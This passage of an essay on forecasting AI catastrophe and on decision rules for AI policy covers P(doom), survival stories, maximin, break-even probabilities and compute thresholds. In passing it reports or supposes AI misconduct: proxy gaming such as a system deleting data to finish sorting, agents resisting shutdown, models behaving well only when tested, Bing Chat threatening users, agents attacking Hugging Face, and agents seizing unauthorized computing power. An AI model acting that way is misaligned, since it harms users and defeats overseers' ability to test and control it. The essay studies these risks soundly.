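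Tokson also thinks history can support an estimate if the forecaster divides the catastrophe into parts. Past breakthroughs and the growth of AI abilities bear on whether anyone will build superhuman AI. Existing failures bear on whether its goals would conflict with ours. For example, a system meant to sort data quickly deleted all of it because that was quickest. To judge what might follow, he looks at what humans have done to less capable species, which now go extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives an overall risk.

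But a forecaster who divides the problem must still choose which cases to count. Most species that people carry to a new place cause no extinctions, so counting all of them would give a much lower figure than counting only the disasters. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the tournament, at least half of the AI experts gave 3% or less, though that figure covers only extinction by 2100.

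Forecasters also reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to use numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" gives it a low probability without saying how low. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. On Metaculus, the average forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Commentators published confident articles on both sides during those weeks, and Russia invaded on 24 February. An invasion is much easier to forecast than extinction, since wars are common and the question resolved within months. The example shows that numbers can help people follow a changing situation, but not that a P(doom) of 10% is accurate.

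### Whether general principles escape the same attack

Much of the case against P(doom) also applies to the argument from general principles. Neither can draw on a reference class for an AI takeover, because none exists. Turner's and Tarsney's theorems are a theory of sorts, but they describe idealized agents, and nobody has tested a theory of how trained systems might take over. Correctly predicting a model's loss or test scores doesn't show that someone is a good judge of the last step to catastrophe.

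The earlier steps have better support, because scaling laws have held when tested on larger training runs and the many known cases of proxy gaming form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections therefore apply mainly to the inference from capable systems with the wrong goals to the loss of human control.

Principles also meet the demand for an explanation better than bare numbers do. Citizens who hear only "10%" can only decide whether to trust the forecaster, but if they hear that most goals are easier to achieve if one stays switched on, they can consider whether that is true and whether it applies. However, the harshest policies would be justified by the premise that training will produce powerful systems willing to disempower people, and this is the kind of premise that reasonable people reject.

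The forecasters object that a principle with no checkable predictions cannot be tested, so they would ask its supporters to commit to some. Suppose a supporter of instrumental convergence gives a 60% chance, and a critic 5%, that within two years investigators will document an AI agent in ordinary commercial use obtaining unauthorized computing power. The result would favour the supporter by 12 to 1 if this happens, and the critic by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, if it doesn't. Neither result would settle whether AI will take over, but either would give them some evidence about the principle.

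Good questions of this kind may be hard to find. The tournament's report found that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect similar developments over the next few years, what happens in those years will do little to settle their dispute about the rest of the century.

Forecasters add that anyone who acts on a principle has already assumed a probability. If a halt is justified only when the danger has at least a one-in-three chance of being real, anyone who supports the halt is acting as if the chance is that high, even if they decline to give a number. The easy calls of Yudkowsky and Soares are also forecasts, with a probability close to 100% and no date. Supporters of precaution can use a decision rule that ignores probabilities, as Tokson does when he looks only at worst cases. But someone still has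 to decide which worst cases are plausible enough to count, and that decision is at least a rough judgement of probability.

### From survival stories to rough probabilities

Some philosophers have tried to get from general considerations to numbers openly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years, and describe four ways:

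- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- *Alignment*: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: some systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Destruction here covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices.

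Each way has its own difficulty. Talent and money are pouring into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A lasting ban needs worldwide agreement, but each country and company would gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to succeed despite conflicts over resources and over human attempts to control AI. Oversight would have to keep working as systems grew stronger, even though developers would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

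To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier layers of protection have failed:

| Type of person | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
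| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

They think that the strong optimist is unreasonable given the difficulties, and that the risk is at least about 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure of either kind of plateau must put the chance that either alignment or oversight succeeds at 75% or more to keep the risk to 5%.

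Narayanan and Kapoor would call every figure in the table a guess, and the method doesn't address that objection. The result also depends on how many layers the future is divided into. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing, three layers would give a risk of 12.5% and five would give about 3%. This is the reverse of the problem with splitting an argument for catastrophe into more steps, because here each extra layer makes survival look more likely. Cappelen and colleagues accept that others might add further survival stories, but don't think this would save the strong optimist's position.

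The table is more useful for showing where people disagree. With four equal layers, a 3% risk means each has a 58% chance of working, and a 0.38% risk means each has a 75% chance. This is only an illustration, since the tournament's medians were for 2100 and did not come from such a model, but it shows how an eightfold disagreement about doom can come from fairly ordinary differences of opinion about the layers. Evidence on scaling laws bears on the first layer and evidence on instrumental convergence on the third, but neither helps much in judging whether countries could agree on a ban.

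### How forecasts about AI have turned out

By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
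| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in language models would raise all four results, so it is fairer to call this one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 for the whole set, and the experts' forecasts about one in 500.

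AI has also progressed faster than later forecasts implied. In a late 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the best time horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

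The errors aren't all in the same direction. Tournament participants were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a different group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Predicted dates for human-level AI have moved both earlier and later too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Metaculus forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened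 at all. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates are not directly comparable with those on Metaculus because the survey set a demanding standard, requiring the system to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These misses are good evidence that respected forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves on tests, but they don't show that the same people underestimate the danger. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results, but that is a weak reason to trust their 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between a participant's accuracy and their view of long-run risk. The misses also don't justify assuming that AI will always beat predictions.

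Individual participants did no better than a simple program that extended each current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. This supports the argument from general principles, since it shows that a rough regularity can do as well as an expert's detailed judgement. However, the program could only extend measured trends, and there is no such trend for an AI takeover.

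### Probabilities that depend on the policy

The institute has since tried to narrow that gap by forecasting smaller disasters. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, uses AI models to estimate the chance that AI will cause harms of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the loss of 10% of humanity. Harford notes that people can observe the smaller losses, which might help in estimating the chance of larger ones. Astronomers use small asteroids in this way, but they know how the frequency of impacts changes with size, whereas an AI system seizing control might be a different kind of event from the accidents that preceded it.

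The models estimate the chance that AI will kill around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who give such a catastrophe a 0.3% probability before the end of 2030, rising to 2% for 2050.

A government could not choose a policy from a figure of this kind alone, even if it were accurate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The chance of disaster is then close to zero, but only because of the effort to prevent it, so the low number does not justify cancelling the effort. A low P(doom) may likewise depend on the assumption that governments will regulate AI.

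An official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. A law that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would prevent ten times as much expected harm as one that cut it from 20% to 19.9%, although the second addresses a much larger danger. Estimating that change requires a *conditional forecast*, which gives the probability of an outcome if someone takes a certain action. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

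## Decision rules for acting without reliable probabilities

An official has to decide whether to adopt a policy even without a trustworthy forecast of what it would achieve. Some decision rules need only a rough bound on the probability of harm, and others need no probability at all. An example with made-up numbers shows how these rules work and how a small change can reverse the decision.

### Restrict or proceed

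Suppose a general principle implies that unrestricted AI development will end in a catastrophe costing 1,000 units. A restriction would cost 10 units and halve the damage. If the principle is false, there is no catastrophe, and proceeding without the restriction costs nothing.

| Cost of each choice | Principle true | Principle false |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 510 | 10 |
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 |

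The official can compare expected costs, as in the earlier calculation for a reporting rule and a halt. If p is the probability that the principle is true, restricting has an expected cost of 10 + 500p, and proceeding has an expected cost of 1,000p. Restricting is cheaper when

p > 10/500 = 2%.

This 2% is the *break-even probability*. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give the same calculation for a doctor who must either monitor a patient or begin aggressive treatment before knowing whether the patient is ill. A doctor who is sure the chance of illness is above the break-even point doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 40%. Likewise, an official who is confident that p is above 2% doesn't need a forecast.

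The break-even probability depends on the policy, though. It would be 20% if the restriction cost 100, and 10% if the restriction cost 10 but prevented only a tenth of the damage.

*Maximin* and *minimax regret* are decision rules that use no probabilities. Under maximin, an official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest possible loss is 510 from restricting and 1,000 from proceeding, so maximin favours restricting. Under minimax regret, the official chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Restricting needlessly loses 10 more than proceeding would, while proceeding when the principle is true loses 490 more than restricting would, so minimax regret also favours restricting.

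Maximin can favour different choices depending on whether a restriction reduces the amount of harm or makes the harm less likely. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, call the first mitigation and the second prevention. The restriction in the example is mitigation. Suppose it instead halved the chance of the catastrophe and left its size unchanged. The expected cost would be the same, but the worst outcome of restricting would now be 1,010, because the catastrophe might still happen after the official had paid for the restriction. Maximin would then favour proceeding. Minimax regret would still favour restricting, since that wastes at most 10, while proceeding could turn out 990 worse than restricting. Maximin is therefore a poor guide to measures such as a safety test that catches half of all dangerous models.

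### When the restriction might be the disaster

Restricting AI could also do great harm. A less careful rival might build the technology first, or a badly needed medicine might arrive too late. Suppose this harm would be a loss of 1,000, on top of the loss of 10 from the restriction itself, and that proceeding would have caused no loss.

| | Principle true | Principle false, no harm | Restriction backfires | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
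|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 510 | 10 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 490 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both favour proceeding, even though nobody has shown that the restriction is likely to backfire, because neither rule takes probabilities into account.

This example illustrates the earlier objection that a precautionary principle can forbid the precautions it demands. Turner and Hartzell report that the philosopher Neil Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", which demands precautions against any catastrophe that is possible for all anyone knows. Manson objected that any precaution might, for all anyone knows, lead to a catastrophe too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between.

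Maximin's answer here depends on small differences between invented numbers. If the backfiring restriction cost 980 instead of 1,000, the worst outcome of restricting would be 990, and maximin would favour restricting again. Minimax regret would favour restricting only if that cost fell below 480. The two rules give different answers for any cost between 480 and 990.

Expected cost changes more gradually. If q is the probability that the restriction backfires, restricting is cheaper when

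p > 2% + 2q.

If q is 0.5%, p must be above 3%, and if q is 10%, p must be above 22%. An official can use this formula with rough figures, but must still compare how likely the two disasters are.

### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

In a 2006 paper, Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only for decisions that meet conditions he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

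Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, and many people doubt that anyone has a reliable probability for it. The condition about gains is harder to meet. In the two-state example, proceeding saves at most 10 compared with restricting, and nobody would risk a catastrophe for that. A duty to test models before release might fit this description, but a long halt does not, because advanced AI might bring very large benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent even 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean six million more deaths. Bostrom points out that everyone now alive is on course to die within decades, which makes the possible gain larger still.

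Supporters of a halt can reply that a delay only postpones these benefits, while extinction would destroy them. This reply is strong if the concern is humanity's long-term future, but weak for people who will die during the delay. AI therefore seems to meet the condition for restrictions that sacrifice little, but probably not for a long halt, unless future generations count for much more than people alive today.

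Gardiner's reasoning also requires that even the worst outcome of the cautious option be tolerable. In the example, restricting could still lead to a loss of 510, which isn't tolerable if 1,000 units stands for the death of everyone. A halt that worked perfectly might meet the requirement, but it would also give up the most benefits.

Philosophers disagree about whether maximin captures the purpose of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about central cases, and argues that no single decision rule could capture them. Instead, it draws on several precautionary practices in navigation.

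Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares two reasons for caution. One is that we don't know the probabilities and so should assume that they are unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when we do know the probabilities, and Buchak thinks this is the better foundation for precaution. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 1% in the two-state example, so that the expected cost is 10 for proceeding and 15 for restricting. If an official gives the catastrophe three times its normal weight, as though its probability were 3%, these figures become 30 and 25. The official then restricts, without claiming that the probability is uncertain.

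The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed in 1984 that people give more weight to predictions of doom than of bliss. As Turner and Hartzell point out, he didn't say how much more. Buchak's approach makes that choice explicit, but an official who tripled the weight would still have to defend that decision to people who would have doubled it or left it alone.

### Whether precaution contradicts itself

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between options. He proved two theorems, each showing that a version of the principle conflicts with other reasonable requirements.

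One theorem concerns a rule under which options with a lower chance of catastrophe rank higher and options with equal chances tie. Suppose one AI project has a 2% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion, while a rival project has the reverse. Both have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so they tie. But anyone who wants worse outcomes to be less likely must prefer the first project, because it has the smaller chance of killing a billion.

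A supporter of precaution could escape this contradiction by giving up the part about ties. Peterson's other theorem is harder to avoid. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains that this theorem uses a weaker version of the principle, which says we should reject an option that is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad catastrophe, if neither chance is negligible. Peterson combines this with two standard requirements, that preferences be complete and consistent and that we never prefer an option that does no better than the alternative in any situation. He also requires that some non-negligible reduction in the chance of catastrophe can exactly make up for a worse mix of ordinary outcomes. These four requirements cannot all be met.

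Boyer-Kassem objects that the theorem assumes decision-makers can list the possible outcomes, although precaution often matters most when they can't, as with ozone depletion. He also objects that the condition about trade-offs contradicts the idea behind precaution, which is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for certain losses. He therefore finds it unsurprising that a contradiction follows.

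His other objection is that Peterson's version looks only at the most likely route to catastrophe. Suppose a repair team can stop a leak at a nuclear plant in either of two ways. One method kills the team in a single situation with a 10% chance. The other kills them in any of eight situations with a chance of about 4% each, or 32% in total. Peterson's principle compares 10% with 4% and favours the method that is three times as dangerous. (The percentages are mine, but the structure is Boyer-Kassem's.)

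*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends both theorems to cases in which people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the values. One of his examples is the uncertainty over whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives. His version of the principle counts every situation that leads to the catastrophe, so the leaking plant example does not affect it. He answers the objection about unknown outcomes by saying that the principle has no interesting use unless people can specify some outcomes, at least roughly.

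Stewart also replaces Peterson's condition about trade-offs with a much weaker one, which requires only one case in which it is acceptable to choose an option that is sufficiently more likely to bring a catastrophe. For example, one research programme might have a 10% chance of curing most cancers and a 1% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise produce a modest drug. A bolder programme might have a 90% chance of the cure and a 2% chance of catastrophe. If 2% counts as sufficiently more likely than 1%, anyone who thinks choosing the bolder programme is acceptable has rejected the precautionary rule.

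Strict supporters of precaution can still consistently refuse any noticeable increase in the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. But then they cannot also claim to weigh harms against benefits in the ordinary way, and few governments would accept such a rule. Governments allow research on dangerous viruses, for example, partly because of the vaccines it may produce.

### Using a range of probabilities

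Stewart suggests applying expected-loss reasoning first and worst-case reasoning second. An official starts with a range of probabilities and keeps each option that has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the range. From those, the official chooses the option whose highest expected loss across the range is lowest. This second step, called *Γ-maximin*, becomes ordinary maximin if the official rules out no probabilities, and ordinary minimization of expected loss if the range shrinks to a single probability. Other philosophers reverse the order and avoid catastrophe before they compare expected benefits.

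Minimax regret can use a range as well. In the medical example, Dominitz and Manski report that the choice depends on whether the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability. The same is true of the example with two states, whose break-even probability is 2%:

| Range for p | Options that pass the first step | Γ-maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
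| 0.38% to 3% | Both | Restrict | Proceed |
| 0.5% to 10% | Both | Restrict | Restrict |

The middle range runs from the superforecasters' median to the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament. Γ-maximin uses the top of the range, 3%, which is above 2%. Minimax regret uses the midpoint, 1.69%, which is below it. Two careful officials could therefore agree on the evidence, the costs and the range, and still choose different policies. (The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, and nobody has shown that any restriction would halve the damage, so the table is not advice on real policy.)

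Using ranges also means that the mere possibility of a restriction backfiring is not enough to reject it. Suppose p could be as high as 3%. If q could be as high as 1%, the highest expected loss is 35 from restricting and 30 from proceeding, so Γ-maximin favours proceeding. If there is good reason to think q is no higher than 0.1%, the highest expected loss from restricting falls to 26, and Γ-maximin favours restricting.

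A probability is either inside a range or outside it, and a situation is either on the official's list of possibilities or off it. Dominitz and Manski instead give each situation a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1. An official can multiply each regret by the weight of its situation. If the situation in which the principle is true has a weight of 1, restricting has the smaller weighted regret as long as the situation in which the restriction backfires has a weight below about 0.49 (490/1,010).

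The same weights don't work well with maximin. If every outcome is a gain, a situation with a weight of zero gives every option a score of zero, so a situation the official considers impossible makes all the options look equally good. Regret avoids this problem because it measures each option against the best one available. It is less clear how an official would choose the weights, and Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision-makers find them useful.

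They also allow for dangers that nobody has thought of. Suppose p is 1% based on known risks, so that proceeding is better by 5 units. An official might give unforeseen outcomes a weight of 0.02 and assume that proceeding would be at least 400 units worse than restricting in each of them. That adds at least 8 units to the case for restricting, which is enough to reverse the choice.

The calculation depends on assuming that proceeding brings worse surprises than restricting. One possible reason for assuming this is the record of early warnings that governments ignored, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes as a motive for reforming risk regulation. That record gives the assumption some support, but restrictions can bring bad surprises too, and the record doesn't show how often they do.

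### One decision or many

Even with agreed numbers, an official has to decide which choices to evaluate together. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argues that the precautionary principle doesn't determine how to group choices, and that grouping them differently can reverse what the principle recommends.

Vredenburgh's article replies to the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues and uses a distinction from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024). A *decisive* risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a deliberate nuclear war. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken connected systems until a shock causes a collapse. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis in which banks gradually lose their ability to absorb losses and nobody corrects the problem in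 time.

Accumulative risks are hard for a precautionary rule to handle because each new use of AI adds so little risk. Decisive risks can have the same structure if each slightly more capable model adds a little to the chance of extinction. Vredenburgh draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who calls these *cumulative risk* cases. One more model, considered alone, has obvious benefits and almost no risk, so the precautionary principle may even favour releasing it, although it may call for caution when all such releases are considered together.

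Suppose 100 releases each add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of the catastrophe, for a total of 5%. An official who ignores probabilities below 1% will approve every release but would object to the series as a whole. Comparing expected costs avoids this inconsistency. If restricting each release costs 0.1 and halves the damage it might cause, the restriction saves an expected 0.25 per release, or 25 in total at a cost of 10. It is worthwhile whether the official considers one release or all 100. This is a serious advantage over threshold rules, though it requires estimating very small probabilities.

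Vredenburgh is pessimistic about politicians choosing the wider view, given how they have handled climate change. She also doesn't think governments can rely on an accident to change their minds, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest might happen. A weakened system may withstand one shock after another until it reaches a tipping point, so there may be no useful warning. She recommends ways of measuring the resilience of social systems, similar to the stress tests central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden loss.

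She also thinks it would be wrong for a regulator to keep safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will build support for a ban, because this would use the victims as a mere means to protect others. A regulator who keeps the rules weak for some other reason avoids that objection, but it would then be a matter of luck whether the accident was bad enough to bring about a ban without destroying humanity.

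### Keeping options open

Officials can often also wait until they know more. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more gives extra value to a choice that can be reversed. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but flooding the valley may destroy it for good. If research might reveal how much the valley is worth, the government has a reason to wait that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

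In the two-state example, suppose that p is 1% and that nobody can undo a decision to proceed. If the official has to decide permanently today, proceeding has an expected cost of 10 and restricting has one of 15. Now suppose that a temporary restriction costs 1 unit, and that research during the year will show whether the principle is true. There is a 99% chance that the official can lift the restriction after paying 1 unit, and a 1% chance that the official has to keep it, for a total cost of 511. The expected cost of waiting is

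0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 511 = 6.1.

Waiting is better than either permanent choice, even though p is below the break-even probability of 2%. It is better only because of the research. An official who waited a year, learned nothing and then proceeded would have an expected loss of 11.

If the research never raises a false alarm, waiting is worthwhile as long as the research would detect a true danger at least a little more than one time in five. Even that rate may be hard to achieve with AI models that behave well when they recognize a test. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe won't happen during the year and that officials will lift the restriction if the research finds no danger.

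Some choices about AI fit this pattern well. A company that keeps a model's parameters private can publish them later, but once it publishes them, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. But delaying AI development as a whole can also do permanent harm. Patients may die, or a less careful rival may gain a lead that nobody can reverse. In the example, a 0.4% chance that the year's delay would cause a loss of 1,000 units is enough to make waiting worse than proceeding. The argument from reversibility is therefore strongest for short restrictions that produce useful information.

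### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God is unlikely to exist, because the possible reward is infinite and believing means giving up little. Critics say arguments for precaution about AI work the same way. Once someone describes a large enough catastrophe, even a minute probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. In the two-state example, raising the loss from the catastrophe from 1,000 to a trillion lowers the break-even probability from 2% to one in 50 billion.

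The traditional reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. For all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle has the same structure, since the precaution might cause the disaster. The example with three states shows what this does to the argument. Suppose the catastrophe and the backfiring restriction would each cost C units. Restricting then has the lower expected cost when

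p > 20/C + 2q.

As C grows, 20/C shrinks towards zero, and the condition becomes p > 2q. Extremely high stakes therefore make the cost of the restriction unimportant, but the official still needs evidence that the danger is more than twice as likely as the backfire.

Small probabilities alone don't make an argument Pascalian. People wear seat belts on short trips, when the chance of a fatal crash is far below one in a million. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, says that philosophers like to invent gods with strange motives, but safety engineers at nuclear plants can't reason this way because they have real decisions to make. Engineers can justify a backup cooling pump because they know how a reactor overheats and have no comparable reason to think the pump will cause a meltdown.

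A general principle avoids the objection if it gives a reason to take one disaster more seriously than its opposite, and if the policy would still be worthwhile with large but finite stakes. If the only reason to worry about an AI takeover were that nobody can rule it out, one could just as easily worry about a superintelligent system that destroys humanity for having delayed it. Instrumental convergence partly breaks this tie because it gives a reason to expect agents with many different goals to avoid being shut down, and nobody has a similar argument that they would punish delay. But it gives no reason to dismiss more ordinary dangers of restriction, such as a reckless rival taking the lead or a pandemic that a delayed medicine would have stopped. There is separate evidence for those dangers, and an official would have to weigh it against the evidence for the principle.

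## Which AI policies a general principle can support

Policies differ in how much an official needs to know before adopting them. A duty to report incidents is useful whether a dangerous system arrives in two years or in twenty, while a worldwide halt makes sense only if the danger is large, fairly likely and near. A general principle that doesn't predict when the danger will arrive therefore supports policies like incident reporting much better than policies like a worldwide halt.

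| Policy | What officials need to know about timing | About the size of the risk | About how the harm would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, audits and incident disclosure | Almost nothing | Enough to justify some paperwork | Almost nothing |
| Duties above a compute threshold | Little, if they can update the threshold | Enough to justify the duties | That risk tends to grow with training computation |
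| If-then commitments | How fast abilities grow compared with how long safeguards take | Enough to justify the safeguards | Which ability is dangerous and how to test for it |
| Building the state's capacity to regulate | That preparation may take longer than the warning allows | Enough to justify public spending | The broad kinds of crisis to expect |
| A halt | That the danger is near enough to justify the cost | That it is large and fairly likely | That developers would fail to make such systems safe, and that the halt would hold |

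### Gathering evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that some rules avoid this dilemma. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule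 sooner if that rule would produce the missing evidence.

They were answering politicians, investors and researchers who had called for "evidence-based" AI policy, some of whom opposed rules against harms that nobody had yet observed. They replied that the existing evidence is skewed. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely.

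Casper and colleagues list 15 goals, most of which involve documentation. Developers would register their most advanced models, commission outside risk assessments, describe their procedures for shutting a model down, and report serious incidents. Companies now have a reason not to write dangers down, since lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in court. If every developer had to keep such records, a court could compare one company's precautions with its competitors'. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and the United States only one, the creation of a government AI institute. California has since written several of the others into law.

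Proxy gaming provides the most specific support for these rules, because it is a reason not to take a developer's test scores at face value and to let outsiders examine how a model achieved them. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators used transcripts held by OpenAI to work out what the agents were trying to do, which they could not have learned from published scores. Scaling laws are a reason to repeat the examination for each new model, since it will probably be more capable than the last one that passed. Neither argument depends on predicting when particular capabilities will arrive or whether AI will seek power.

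But companies can game measures too. If a low number of incidents makes a company look safe, it has a reason to define "incident" narrowly. Casper and colleagues also dismiss the burden a little too quickly. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from a duty to register "practically negligible", which is probably right, but a thorough outside assessment takes much more work, some of it from people who would otherwise be making the model safer. Amodei's fear that unimportant items will absorb most of the compliance effort applies to process rules as well.

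Some developers worry that their reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but point out that legislators would first have to find the reports persuasive. It would be odd to deny a democracy information about the products it uses because that information might lead it to regulate them more strictly.

Rules that generate evidence have wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes agreement among AI researchers worldwide, calls for governments to set up better reporting by the most advanced developers. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend such rules, although Casper and colleagues had criticized an earlier article by Bommasani and 16 others for proposing milestones too vague to act on. The California report adds that incident reports may reveal problems that existing agencies can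 handle without new powers over AI.

### Compute thresholds

Few legislators want reporting rules to burden every student who trains a small model, and compute thresholds offer a simple way to limit who must report. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the reasoning starts from scaling laws. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, so computation is a rough guide to which models deserve attention.

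Three laws use this approach as of October 2026:

| Law | Threshold, in operations | Status | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
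| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A 2023 American executive order also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Scaling laws don't provide a reason to choose either number. Chinchilla was trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations in 2022. The 2024 refit of its formula predicts a loss of about 1.91 for a model trained efficiently with 10²⁵ operations and about 1.88 for one trained with 10²⁶. The curve doesn't show where models become dangerous, so legislators had to pick a number for other reasons, such as how many developers they wanted to cover.

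Casper and colleagues think such a crude line is good enough for process rules, because a mistake only makes some company do unnecessary paperwork. Until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, there may be no workable alternative. Casper and colleagues would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before anyone used the same line to forbid a model. Bommasani and colleagues also call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to keep the power to change both the number and the metric.

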